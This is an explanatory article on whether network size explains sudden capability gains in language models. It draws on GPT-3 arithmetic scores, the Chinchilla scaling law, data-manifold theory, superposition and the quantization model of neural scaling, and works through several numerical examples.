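# Does model size explain sudden capability gains? Capacity thresholds, data manifolds and the loss landscape

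## What is a sudden capability gain, and how could model size explain one?

A sudden capability gain is a sharp rise in a neural network's performance on a task, from about the level of guessing to a useful level, with a modest increase in the network's size or length of training. Most reported cases involve language models, which predict the next piece of a text. One proposed explanation is that a network must reach a certain size before it has enough capacity for the skill.

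The standard example is arithmetic in GPT-3, a family of eight language models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced the family, tested the models on 2,000 random problems for each arithmetic task. Each problem followed fifty solved examples, a method known as few-shot prompting, and only exactly correct answers counted. On three-digit addition, the model with 6.7 billion parameters scored 0.9%, the one with 13 billion scored 8.4%, and the one with 175 billion scored 80.4% (80.2% in the paper's main text).

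The large model had probably not memorised the answers. The researchers searched its training text for the 2,000 addition problems and found 17 of them, or 0.8%. Many of its wrong answers also came from failing to carry a 1, which is an error of calculation rather than recall. It is harder to tell how abrupt the rise was. OpenAI trained no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold gap, so the scores fit a sudden jump somewhere in that range about as well as a steady climb across it. The models also did not improve this way on every task. On the easier of two anagram tasks, the same three models scored 18.9%, 25.6% and 39.7%.

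### What counts as emergent

A sudden capability gain is usually called an emergent ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines this as an ability that "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models" and that extrapolation from the smaller models would not have predicted. The paper describes performance as typically staying near random up to some threshold of scale, then climbing well above random.

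The definition does not specify how steep the climb must be. An explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's argument depends on both. Accepted examples vary considerably in steepness. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) lists GPT-3's addition alongside a group of Google models whose programs solved a given problem 6% of the time at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion. It is also unclear when an ability counts as present. Wei and colleagues say that three-digit arithmetic emerged in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, although the model of that size got fewer than one addition in ten right. Researchers also disagree on whether a skill is still emergent if a finer score shows it improving steadily.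 The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises this question but does not settle it.

"Scale" is just as loose a term, and can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation. Wei and colleagues mostly plot performance against computation, and they note that a plot against parameters looks much the same. This is because computation and parameters often rise together. For example, OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). A common estimate puts training computation at six operations per parameter per token, so computation within the family rises in proportion to size. We therefore cannot tell from the addition scores whether the extra parameters or the extra computation made the difference.

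In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object to calling a sudden capability gain "emergence". They argue that in complexity science, a claim of emergence requires a new and more compact description of how the system works, but does not require abruptness. "Jump" is a safer word when the only observation is that a score rose steeply.

### Parameters, loss and the landscape

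A parameter, or weight, is one adjustable number. The straight line y = wx + b has two, w and b. A neural network is a much longer formula with many nonlinear steps, and N is the number of parameters it has.

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts its data. For a language model, the loss at one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. In the text "12 + 7 = 19", the loss at "19" is 0.69 if the model assigned it a probability of one half, 2.30 if it assigned one tenth, and zero if it was certain. The training loss is the average of these losses over all the tokens in the training text.

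Gradient descent lowers the loss by computing its slope with respect to each weight and moving the weight a little way downhill, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η scales the step. For example, if the loss is L(w) = (w − 3)² and w starts at 0 with η = 0.1, the slope is −6, so the first step moves w to 0.6. The second moves it to 1.08, and with further steps w converges to 3.

The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the weights. With one weight it is a curve, in this example a single valley with its floor at 3. With two weights it is a surface. With N weights it is a surface over N dimensions, which nobody can draw, but it has the same kinds of features. A minimum is the floor of a valley. A saddle is a point where every slope is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions. A plateau is a region so flat that gradient descent barely moves.

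A network with only two weights can have a saddle surrounded by a plateau. Suppose the network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and the correct output is the same as the input. For an input of 1, the loss is L(u, v) = (uv − 1)². At u = v = 0, both slopes are zero but the loss is 1, while every point with uv = 1 has a loss of zero. If gradient descent starts near the saddle, at u = v = 0.0001, with a learning rate of η = 0.01, the loss takes about 400 steps to fall from 1 to 0.81, and then only about 110 more to reach 0.01. The network improves suddenly after a long period of little visible progress, even though its size never changes.

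### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the resources spent on training. The most familiar one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L₀ (E in the paper) is the loss that even an ideal predictor would incur, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The term A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, even with perfect training. The term B/D^β is the loss added by training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. In the original fit, A is 406.4, B is 410.7, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28. With that α,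 every doubling of N reduces A/N^α by about 21%.

Here are four GPT-3 models with their few-shot scores, approximate training computation and the formula's size term. The formula was fitted to different models and text, so the last column is only a rough estimate.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Training operations (6ND) | A/N^α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 0.25 |
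| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.9% | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.19 |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% | 2.3 × 10²² | 0.15 |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.06 |

D is the same in every row, so the last column accounts for all of the predicted difference in loss between the models. Its values decline smoothly, with no jump at the size where addition appears, because a sum of power laws has no jumps. The law describes the average loss over all text, and three-digit sums are a tiny part of that text.

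The formula's constants are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the formula to data from the original study and obtained an A of about 482, with a standard error of 125. Its full set of estimates differed from the published set by far more than chance would explain. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used the formula to extrapolate from small runs to larger ones and found that the errors grew with the gap in computation. A newer formula in *Skaling* (2026) fits most of its test cases better, but none of these findings introduces a step into the curve.

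*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the exponents α and β come out nearly equal, so reaching a given loss takes the least compute when developers raise N and D in roughly equal proportion. Developers who do this train their larger models on more data, so a jump in capability between two such models may be due as much to the data as to the size.

### Two kinds of jump, two kinds of capacity

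A jump over size is an abrupt gain between models with different parameter counts. Each point on the curve is a separate network at the end of its training, as in the GPT-3 example. A jump over training is an abrupt gain between two moments in one network's training, as in the example with u and v. Ganguli and colleagues distinguish the two and mention grokking as a case of a jump over training. In grokking, a network starts to perform well on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples.

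The difference matters because a network's parameter count does not change while it trains. If a skill is absent at step 40,000 and appears by step 50,000, the network was always large enough to learn it, so something about training must have caused the delay. A jump over size is harder to interpret. The smaller network may be too small to learn the skill, or both networks may be able to learn it suddenly during training, with only the larger one having done so by the end of its run. Training the smaller network for longer would distinguish these explanations.

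"Capacity" also has two meanings. Expressive capacity is the range of functions a network can compute with some setting of its weights, and storage capacity is the number of bits of arbitrary data it can hold. Wei and colleagues suggest an explanation based on each: a task with l successive reasoning steps may need a network whose depth grows with l, and answering factual questions from memory may need enough parameters to hold the facts.

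A network could add two numbers by storing a table of answers or by calculating the sum. There are a million ordered pairs of numbers below 1,000, and each sum fits into 11 bits, so a complete table takes 11 million bits. At an illustrative rate of one bit per parameter, the table would fill less than a tenth of the smallest GPT-3 model. The schoolbook method of adding column by column and carrying takes far less storage, but the network must be able to carry out its steps in order. The training text didn't contain the complete table anyway, since few of the test problems appeared in it.

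### The capacity explanation as three claims

The idea that size explains sudden gains combines three claims, and each of them can be false while the others are true.

*Small networks cannot represent some narrow features.* A narrow feature is a regularity that covers a thin or rare part of the data, so ignoring it raises the average loss only slightly. Carrying in addition is an example, because it matters only in sums, which are rare in ordinary text. The claim is that below some parameter count N, no setting of the weights produces the skill. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a limit of this kind, a retrieval task that a transformer (the type of network behind GPT-3) cannot solve with fewer than a certain number of layers. But that limit is on depth, and networks with the same parameter count can differ in depth.

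One small network that has the skill refutes the claim for that skill, however it got its weights, but a small network that fails is much weaker evidence, since its training may have missed a solution that exists. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023) reports a counterexample for addition. After training on addition, a model of 300 million parameters added 24-digit numbers with 98% accuracy without writing out intermediate steps. It is less than a twentieth of the size of the GPT-3 model that scored 0.9% on three-digit addition. A weaker claim could still hold, that a small network can represent addition but not addition together with everything else in its training text. This claim is about competition for capacity, and it can be tested by changing the mixture of data while keeping the network the same.

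*Added parameters let the network cover more of the data manifold.* The data manifold is the lower-dimensional surface on or near which real data lie in the space of possible inputs. Photographs of a clock with one moving hand may each have a million pixel values, but if only the hand's angle varies, they all lie along a curve, so the manifold's intrinsic dimension is 1. If the camera's distance also varies, the dimension is 2. According to this explanation, a small network fits the manifold well where data are plentiful and only crudely elsewhere, and extra parameters extend the good fit to more regions.

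The claim would be weaker if extra parameters instead lowered the error by the same proportion in every region. It would also be weaker if a network of fixed size gained the skill as soon as it saw more examples from the relevant region, because the network would then have been short of data. Even if the claim is true, it does not by itself explain a jump. The network could cover more regions gradually, in which case the skill would also improve gradually, so a jump requires the network to learn some region all at once.

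Explaining a sudden gain by capacity also assumes that training reliably converges on the solution once the network is large enough to represent it. But gradient descent may not find a good setting of the weights even when one exists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats what a network can represent and what training reaches as separate questions. The network with weights u and v is a simple example of the difference. It can represent the right answer exactly, yet a run that starts at exactly u = v = 0 never moves, because both slopes are zero there.

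Repeated training runs could provide evidence against this claim. Suppose researchers train several networks of the same size on the same data and vary only the seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. If the claim is true, all of them should gain the skill, provided that training lasts long enough. If some never do, capacity was not sufficient in the sense that the explanation requires. Runs that succeed at widely different times would be weaker evidence against the claim, but they would blur any size threshold measured after a fixed amount of training, because the seed would affect whether a network of a given size had gained the skill by then.

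## Would a growing network pick up a narrow feature of the data suddenly?

Some systems fail below an exact size and succeed once they reach it. *Why do LLMs have emergent properties?*, a post on John D. Cook's website, uses three such examples to argue that sudden gains in language models should not be surprising.

### Exact thresholds

A polynomial with n coefficients can pass exactly through any n points with different x-values, and one with fewer coefficients usually cannot. For points at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 with heights 0, 1, 0 and 1, the smallest total squared error is 1 with one coefficient, 0.8 with two or three, and zero with four. The error drops suddenly at the fourth coefficient because the points zigzag. If the heights are instead 0, 1, 4 and 9.1, which lie almost on a parabola, the errors are 50.1, 4.2, 0.0005 and zero, so the fourth coefficient removes almost no error.

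The post's second example is k-means, a method that summarises data by K centres and measures error by the squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. If the data form ten tight clusters far apart, nine centres leave two clusters sharing a centre, and a tenth removes most of the remaining error. Again, the drop depends on the data. *Fast k-means Seeding Under The Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) fitted power laws to the fall in error on real datasets as the number of centres grows. The fits explained about 95% or more of the variation, so probably no single added centre caused a large drop in error.

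The circuit example is harder to dismiss. It involves a circuit of logic gates that adds one to a byte, a number from 0 to 255, with 255 going back to 0. For any given set of gate types, there is a smallest number of gates, K, that can do this. According to the post, a slightly smaller circuit could handle 7-bit numbers, but it would be no use to someone who needs the right answer for every byte.

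How abrupt the gain looks depends on whether a circuit that adds one to a byte must be right for every byte. A standard design with NOT, AND and XOR gates uses 14 gates for eight bits and 12 for seven. If the 12-gate circuit copies the top bit unchanged, it gives the right answer for 254 of the 256 bytes and fails only on 127 and 255, where a carry has to reach the top bit. Four gates of the same design get 87.5% of the bytes right, and a single gate gets half. Accuracy on individual sums therefore rises gradually with the number of gates.

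For language models, the post restates the circuit argument in terms of a "bit budget". The parameter count limits a model's storage capacity, which researchers have measured, and all the tasks in the training data share that capacity. As models grow, they eventually have enough bits to give some task X a fully accurate algorithm, and the skill seems to appear suddenly. The post offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. The last step is the weak one, because bits for task X could arrive a few at a time, and a partial allocation would still help unless part of an algorithm is useless.

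The post raises a version of this problem. There is evidence that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than an optimal circuit. Each added heuristic would let the model get a few more sums right, so accuracy would rise gradually with size, although the final step from approximate to exact might still look abrupt. One commenter objected that the examples are obvious mathematical facts with little bearing on language models. Answering that objection requires an account of what networks do with extra parameters on real data.

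### Covering the data manifold

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that a network uses added parameters to cut the data manifold into smaller and smaller pieces, and fits each piece separately.

Suppose the manifold is a cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions, and the network has to learn a smooth function on it. Cut the manifold into small cubes of side s. There are 1/s of them along each dimension, so their number is

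N = s^(−d)

If the network gives one constant answer in each small cube, its error there is at most proportional to s, because the function can change only so much over a short distance. The loss is the squared error, so it falls as s², which equals N^(−2/d). If the network instead fits a sloped piece in each cube, the slope takes care of the straight-line part of the change. Only the curvature remains, and that error is proportional to s². Squaring it gives

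L ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

The sloped version suits networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, because these networks compute piecewise linear functions. A ReLU network with N parameters can have far more than N linear pieces, but it cannot set them all independently, so Sharma and Kaplan count roughly one piece per parameter. The exponent also applies to the language-model loss above its floor L₀, because small errors in the probabilities raise that loss in proportion to their square.

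The theory thus predicts a scaling exponent of α ≈ 4/d. In one dimension, doubling N divides the loss by 16. In four dimensions it halves the loss, and in 53 dimensions it lowers the loss by about 5%.

Like the Chinchilla formula, this power law has no jumps. Sharma and Kaplan point out that doubling the resolution in every direction takes 2^d times as many parameters, and that performance should improve smoothly while the resolution changes by such a modest factor. Data with many dimensions should therefore give a smooth curve over many orders of magnitude in N. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) reworks the derivation for functions that are not smooth. The exponent becomes 4h/d, where h is below 1, so the curve is flatter but still has no step.

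### How well the exponent fits

Sharma and Kaplan first tested the relation where they could control the dimension. A "teacher" network with random weights computed a function of 2 to 19 input features, and "student" networks of many sizes learned to copy it from unlimited examples. Sharma and Kaplan measured α from how quickly the students' loss fell as N grew. They estimated d separately, from the activations (internal outputs) of each student's last hidden layer, by comparing each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points on a line, but for only about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions.

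The two estimates agreed closely. The journal version of the work, *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022), gives a best fit of d = 4.08/α for students trained with a cross-entropy loss, the type that language models use. For example, with 12 features, 4/α was 9.97 and the measured dimension was 10.51. The agreement was worst for the teacher with two features, where 4/α was 3.89 and the measured dimension was 1.89. Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, gave 17.8 against 17.0, but the power laws were less clear on three other image datasets.

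Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, placed the covering argument in a wider scheme. When parameters are the bottleneck and data are plentiful, or the reverse, a network is "resolution-limited" and its exponent is proportional to 1/d. When they held one resource fixed and made the other very large, the loss approached its limit in a "variance-limited" way, with an exponent of 1 in the number of examples or the width of the network, whatever the dataset. The exponent again matched 4/d in their teacher and student runs, but they called the relation "less clear" on standard image datasets. Merging the hundred categories of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones did not change the exponent for dataset size, while adding noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it a great deal, which supports the idea that the shape of the inputs matters more than the particular labels.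 In their discussion, they mention GPT-3's few-shot skills as emergent behaviour, but none of their four regimes (two for data, two for parameters) produces a jump.

The predicted exponent also fails in a very simple case. In *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, Liu and Tegmark (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to compute y = x², varying only the width. Since d is 1, the loss should fall in inverse proportion to the fourth power of the width. With ReLU-type units it did at first, but then it fell only in inverse proportion to the width itself. Liu and Tegmark suggest that the wider networks were averaging many similar solutions instead of dividing the line into smaller pieces. They have since marked their theory as questionable but stand by the measurements, which show at least that networks do not always use added capacity to cover the data more finely.

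For language, the fit is poor. An early scaling study of GPT-type models found α ≈ 0.076, so 4/α is about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. The theory predicts only that α is at least 4/d, because simple structure in the data can make the loss fall faster. These numbers are consistent with that prediction but do not confirm it. The method for measuring d is reliable only up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates higher values.

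The estimated dimension also depends on the choice of α. The Chinchilla formula's α of 0.34 gives 4/α ≈ 12. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) attributes the early study's smaller exponent to under-training of its larger models. It uses a different relation, d = 2/α, and derives about 5.7 dimensions from the Chinchilla work. Succi and colleagues show that leaving even a small loss floor out of a fit can turn an exponent of 1/3 into one between 0.05 and 0.10. Estimates for text range from about 6 to 53 dimensions, depending on the fit and the relation used, so the theory has not yet had a serious test on language.

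*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between dimension and scaling inside language models. It studied 844 sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a model's activations by combining a few entries from a large dictionary, across all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The geometry of a layer's activations, including their intrinsic dimension, predicted how quickly the reconstruction error fell as the dictionary grew. On 150 artificial manifolds, where the researchers could vary dimension and curvature separately, dimension governed that rate. This is good evidence for the covering idea, though the study measured the autoencoders' error, not the language models' own loss.

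Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that no existing theory can predict the exponents for any modern language model trained on natural text. They then derive the exponent for the amount of data without using the manifold, from two statistics: how fast correlations between tokens fade with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Their formula matched training runs on two text datasets, but it does not cover the parameter count.

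### A thin direction

Sharma and Kaplan described one way the smooth curve might break. The data manifold could have a "pancake-like structure", with a small width that only models of very large capacity could divide. They offered this as a reason a power law might end, not as an explanation of new skills, and they tested only the simpler case of a loss floor. Still, a narrow feature of the data would appear in their theory as a thin direction of the manifold.

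As an invented example, suppose the data evenly fill a region with length 1 in four directions and width 0.1 in a fifth. A model covers the region with equal cubes of side s and gives one answer in each cube. While s is at least 0.1, a single layer of cubes spans the thin direction, so the model needs s^(−4) cubes and gives the same answer to points that differ only in that direction. At s = 0.1, it uses 10,000 cubes. Smaller cubes also have to be stacked across the thin direction, so the number needed becomes 0.1 × s^(−5). Halving s requires 16 times as many cubes before that point and 32 times as many after it.

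The model now has two things to learn. The main function rises equally steeply in all five directions, so its mean squared error is proportional to 4s² + t², where t is the smaller of s and 0.1. A separate task is to tell whether a point lies in the lower or upper half of the thin direction.

| Side of cube | Number of cubes | Layers across thin direction | Loss on main function | Score on thin-direction task |
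|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 1 | 1.01 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 625 | 1 | 0.17 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 320,000 | 2 | 0.0125 | 100% |
| 0.025 | 10,240,000 | 4 | 0.0031 | 100% |

Performance on the task stays at chance for three rows and then rises above it. The loss curve also bends, but only slightly. From row to row, the exponent α falls from 0.49 to 0.44 to 0.40 and then stays there. With 16 cubes, the thin direction accounts for 1% of the loss, so capturing it would lower the loss very little. By 10,000 cubes, its share has grown to a fifth.

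The rise from 50% to 100% still takes 32 times as many cubes, which is more than the thirteenfold gap in size between the two largest GPT-3 models. With more wide directions, it would take even more cubes. If there were 53 wide directions and one cube per parameter, the cubes would have a side of 0.64 in a model with 13 billion parameters and 0.61 in one with 175 billion. Such a small change in resolution is unlikely to explain the gain in three-digit addition between those two models.

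The thin direction also stays hidden partly because each piece gives a constant answer. A sloped piece could follow a steady rise across the thin direction without dividing it, so only a feature that goes up and down within that small width would have to wait for smaller cubes.

### Looking for thin directions in real data

The measured dimension of a pancake should change with distance. The data in the illustration have four dimensions at large distances and five at distances well below 0.1. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) describes this dependence on scale when explaining how physicists can measure the dimension of collision data. Sharma and Kaplan found a scale effect in GPT-2, where tokens from a single passage gave a dimension of about 7 and tokens from different texts gave at least 90. But if tokens from one passage lie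 closer together than tokens from different texts, this effect is the opposite of what a pancake should show, because a pancake should gain dimensions at close range.

A network's measured dimension should also rise once the network is large enough to divide a thin direction. In Sharma and Kaplan's experiments, the dimension rose by only about 10% from the smallest network to the largest, both for the students and on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10 that is nearly two dimensions, so the result does not rule out a thin direction. The preprint *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) estimates that the paths language models' internal states follow during reasoning have 20 to 25 dimensions regardless of model size, but it also reports that other geometric measures change sharply with size.

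None of these studies traced a bend in a loss curve to a thin direction. The experiment by Zaher and colleagues could hardly have found one, since most layers had only two dictionary sizes in common, and two points cannot show a bend. For now, the pancake is a theoretical possibility that has not been observed.

### What if the pieces are uneven?

A trained network can use cubes of different sizes. Succi and colleagues compare language models to adaptive grids, which engineers use in simulations to put fine cells only where the solution needs them. Sharma and Kaplan have direct evidence of uneven use. They built a teacher that added the outputs of two separate functions, one with three inputs and one with six. The measured dimension was 7.9, but 4/α was only 5.8, close to what the six-input part should give alone. With two three-input functions, the figures were 5.5 and 2.5. The students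 evidently learned the parts separately instead of covering the combined space evenly.

In the thin-direction illustration, a model that could choose the shape of its boxes would need only two of them to answer the question about upper and lower halves. Whether training would favour that cut depends on the loss. Cutting every box in two doubles the number of boxes, whichever direction is cut. This lowers the loss by 0.0075 if the cut is across the thin direction and by 0.75s² if it is across a wide one. The wide cut is therefore the better use of capacity until s falls to 0.1, which again means 10,000 boxes.

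The threshold is the same, but the jump is much sharper. The score now reaches 100% at 20,000 boxes instead of 320,000, and doubling the number of boxes would be enough for any number of wide directions. If the model cut its boxes one at a time, the score would climb steadily between 10,000 and 20,000. If it could handle the thin direction in a separate part, like the students that learned a sum of two functions, two pieces would replace those 10,000 extra boxes, and the cut would become worthwhile much earlier.

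The threshold also depends on the function. If the main function is r times as steep across the thin direction as elsewhere, the cut becomes worthwhile at 10,000/r⁴ boxes. That is 625 boxes for r = 2, and for r = 10 there is no delay. Once the pieces can be uneven, a feature's width matters less than how much of the loss it accounts for. A rare task can be a narrow feature in the same sense.

Real data may have many thin directions of different widths. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) analyses data in which the importance of successive features shrinks as a power law. Such data has no natural cutoff, so a model can always do slightly better by learning another feature. The average loss then has no single bend, even if the model learns each feature abruptly.

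## How can one skill appear abruptly while the total loss falls smoothly?

Many abrupt gains can add up to a smooth loss curve if each one is small. For this to explain the scaling law, something must cause networks to learn a feature all at once, and the gains must add up to a power law.

### One feature in a crowded network

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how networks treat single features, using networks small enough to analyse by hand. The input is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

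h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that stands for feature i in the m-dimensional hidden layer, and b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. The loss is the average over inputs of

Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

Here I_i, the importance of feature i, is how heavily errors on that feature count. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

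Only m directions can lie at right angles to each other in m dimensions. A network that represents more than m features therefore has to let some directions overlap, which is known as superposition. Overlap causes crosstalk: when one feature is active, the outputs for other features pick up traces of it. In a version of the network without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σ I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ I_j (W_i·W_j)²

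where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. Giving a feature a direction of length 1 removes its part of the first sum, but any overlap with other directions adds to the second. In this linear network, representing more than m features never lowers the loss.

The ReLU changes this balance by turning negative outputs into zero. If only one feature is active, crosstalk that pushes another output below zero causes no error, and a slightly negative bias also removes weak positive crosstalk. Superposition therefore adds little error when features are sparse. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data represented only the two most important features, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it represented the top four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

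Elhage and colleagues studied how abruptly a network changes its treatment of a feature, using two features and a single dimension to store them in. They varied the sparsity of both features and made the second between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. The phase diagram has three regions, where the network ignores the second feature, stores both in opposite directions, or gives the second feature the whole dimension.

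The boundaries follow from comparing the losses of these arrangements. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active, and I the importance of the second feature, with the first fixed at 1. If the biases in the shared arrangement are zero, the losses are:

- second feature ignored: I(p/3 − p²/4)
- direction shared: (1 + I)p²/6
- first feature ignored: p/3 − p²/4

Ignoring a feature adds its variance to the loss, because the network's best remaining option is to output the feature's average. Sharing capacity between two features causes errors only when both are active, which happens with probability p² if each is independently active with probability p.

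For p = 0.5, sharing becomes the best arrangement when the importance I passes 2/3. The second feature appears abruptly at that point, as the length of its direction jumps from 0 to 1. The lowest achievable loss is continuous there, at 0.069, and only its slope changes, from 0.104 to 0.042 per unit of importance.

The network is the same size everywhere in the diagram, so the diagram does not by itself show a jump with size. The network can always represent the second feature by using the shared arrangement, but below the boundary this gives a higher average loss than ignoring the feature. A small network may therefore lack a feature because representing it would raise the average loss, even if some setting of the weights could produce it.

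In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) varied the width m instead. Their data had 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 were active at a time. In narrow networks the features split into a represented group, with directions of substantial length, and an unrepresented group, with directions of almost zero length, even though all the features had the same statistics. Wider networks represented more features, until at a critical width they represented all of them. The share of features represented grew continuously with width, even though each feature was either represented or not.

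Ignoring a feature adds the same loss at any width, but the crosstalk from including it shrinks as the network gets wider. Above a critical width, including the feature adds less loss than ignoring it, so the network starts to represent it. Guo and colleagues found that this width grows roughly as E·log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. When some features are more frequent than others, the network represents the frequent ones first.

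### A power law made of steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extend this picture from features to skills. They assume that a network either has a skill or lacks it, that networks learn the most useful skills first, and that the frequencies with which the data call for the skills follow a power law:

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Here p_k is the share of examples that need the k-th most common skill. Suppose each example needs just one skill, and the loss on it is b without the skill and a with it. A network that has the first n skills then has an average loss of

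L = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

For large n, the sum in brackets is close to the area under the curve k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity, which is n^(−α)/α. The loss above its floor is therefore proportional to n^(−α). If each skill takes C parameters, a network with N parameters learns N/C skills, so

L − a ∝ N^(−α)

This has the same form as the size term in the Chinchilla formula, although each skill has an exact size threshold, which is kC parameters for the k-th skill.

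Setting α = 1, C = 1,000, a = 0 and b = 1 illustrates how the steps disappear in the total loss. The five most common skills then account for 60.8%, 15.2%, 6.8%, 3.8% and 2.4% of the examples.

| Parameters | Skills learned | Total loss | Loss on fifth skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.240 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 0.135 | 1 |
| 8,000 | 8 | 0.071 | 0 |
| 16,000 | 16 | 0.037 | 0 |

Each doubling of the parameters roughly halves the total loss, as the formula predicts for α = 1. At 5,000 parameters, the fifth skill goes from absent to perfect, but the total loss falls only from 0.135 to 0.110. Later steps are harder to see because the n-th skill removes only about α/n of the loss that remains above the floor. For α = 0.083, a value Michaud and colleagues measured in language models, the thousandth skill removes less than 0.01% of that loss.

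Data and training time give a different exponent from model size. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the dataset needed to learn the k-th skill grows in proportion to 1/p_k, or k^(α+1). The loss then falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), where D is the number of examples. The same exponent applies to training steps if the number of steps needed to learn a skill is also proportional to 1/p_k.

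### Five hundred parity tasks

To test the model, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 tasks, known as multitask sparse parity. Each input contains 100 random task bits and 500 control bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it indicates the task. Each task has its own three randomly chosen task bits, and the answer is whether their sum is odd or even. Finding only one or two of the three bits doesn't help, because they give no information about the answer. The researchers set α to 0.4, which makes the most common task about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

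In one experiment, networks with one hidden layer trained for 200,000 steps on fresh examples. Only their width varied, from 10 to 500 neurons. Each task had an approximate minimum width below which networks did not learn it. Wider networks learned more tasks, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss followed a power law.

In the same experiments, the loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped suddenly within a single training run. The drops came at different times for different tasks, while the average loss fell smoothly.

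The exponents did not match the theory exactly. The exponent for parameters was lower than α when α was small and higher when α was large. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's size may affect how well it trains as well as how much it can hold. Rare tasks also took less extra time to learn than expected, with learning time growing as p_k^(−0.81) instead of 1/p_k. The loss fell with training steps with an exponent of about 0.45, while the theory predicted 0.29.

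Results were noisier across network widths than across amounts of data, possibly because the initial weights influenced which tasks a network learned. The experiment shows that discrete skills can produce a smooth scaling law, but not that language consists of discrete skills, because the researchers built the discreteness into the data.

### Individual tokens in language models

Michaud and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. They recorded each model's loss on about 10 million individual tokens. The average loss of the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit the trend.

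Michaud and colleagues report that the loss dropped abruptly at one model size on some tokens, but improved at several sizes on "most tokens." They give no percentage. Unlike in the parity tasks, the losses did not divide into a low group and a high group.

The quantization model can accommodate these gradual curves. If predicting a token depends on many skills, and models acquire those skills at different sizes, the loss on that token will fall in many small steps. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes, and tokens that depend on a single skill monogenic. But with enough skills per token, any smooth curve fits this description, and the researchers acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. The abrupt drops are uncertain too, because ruling out chance would require several training runs at each size.

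They also looked for the skills themselves in the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted well and computed the gradient of the loss on each one. Tokens with similar gradients probably depend on the same weights, so the researchers grouped them into clusters. Many clusters matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numerical sequence. Cluster size fell with rank roughly as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, whereas the model's scaling law implies −1.08.

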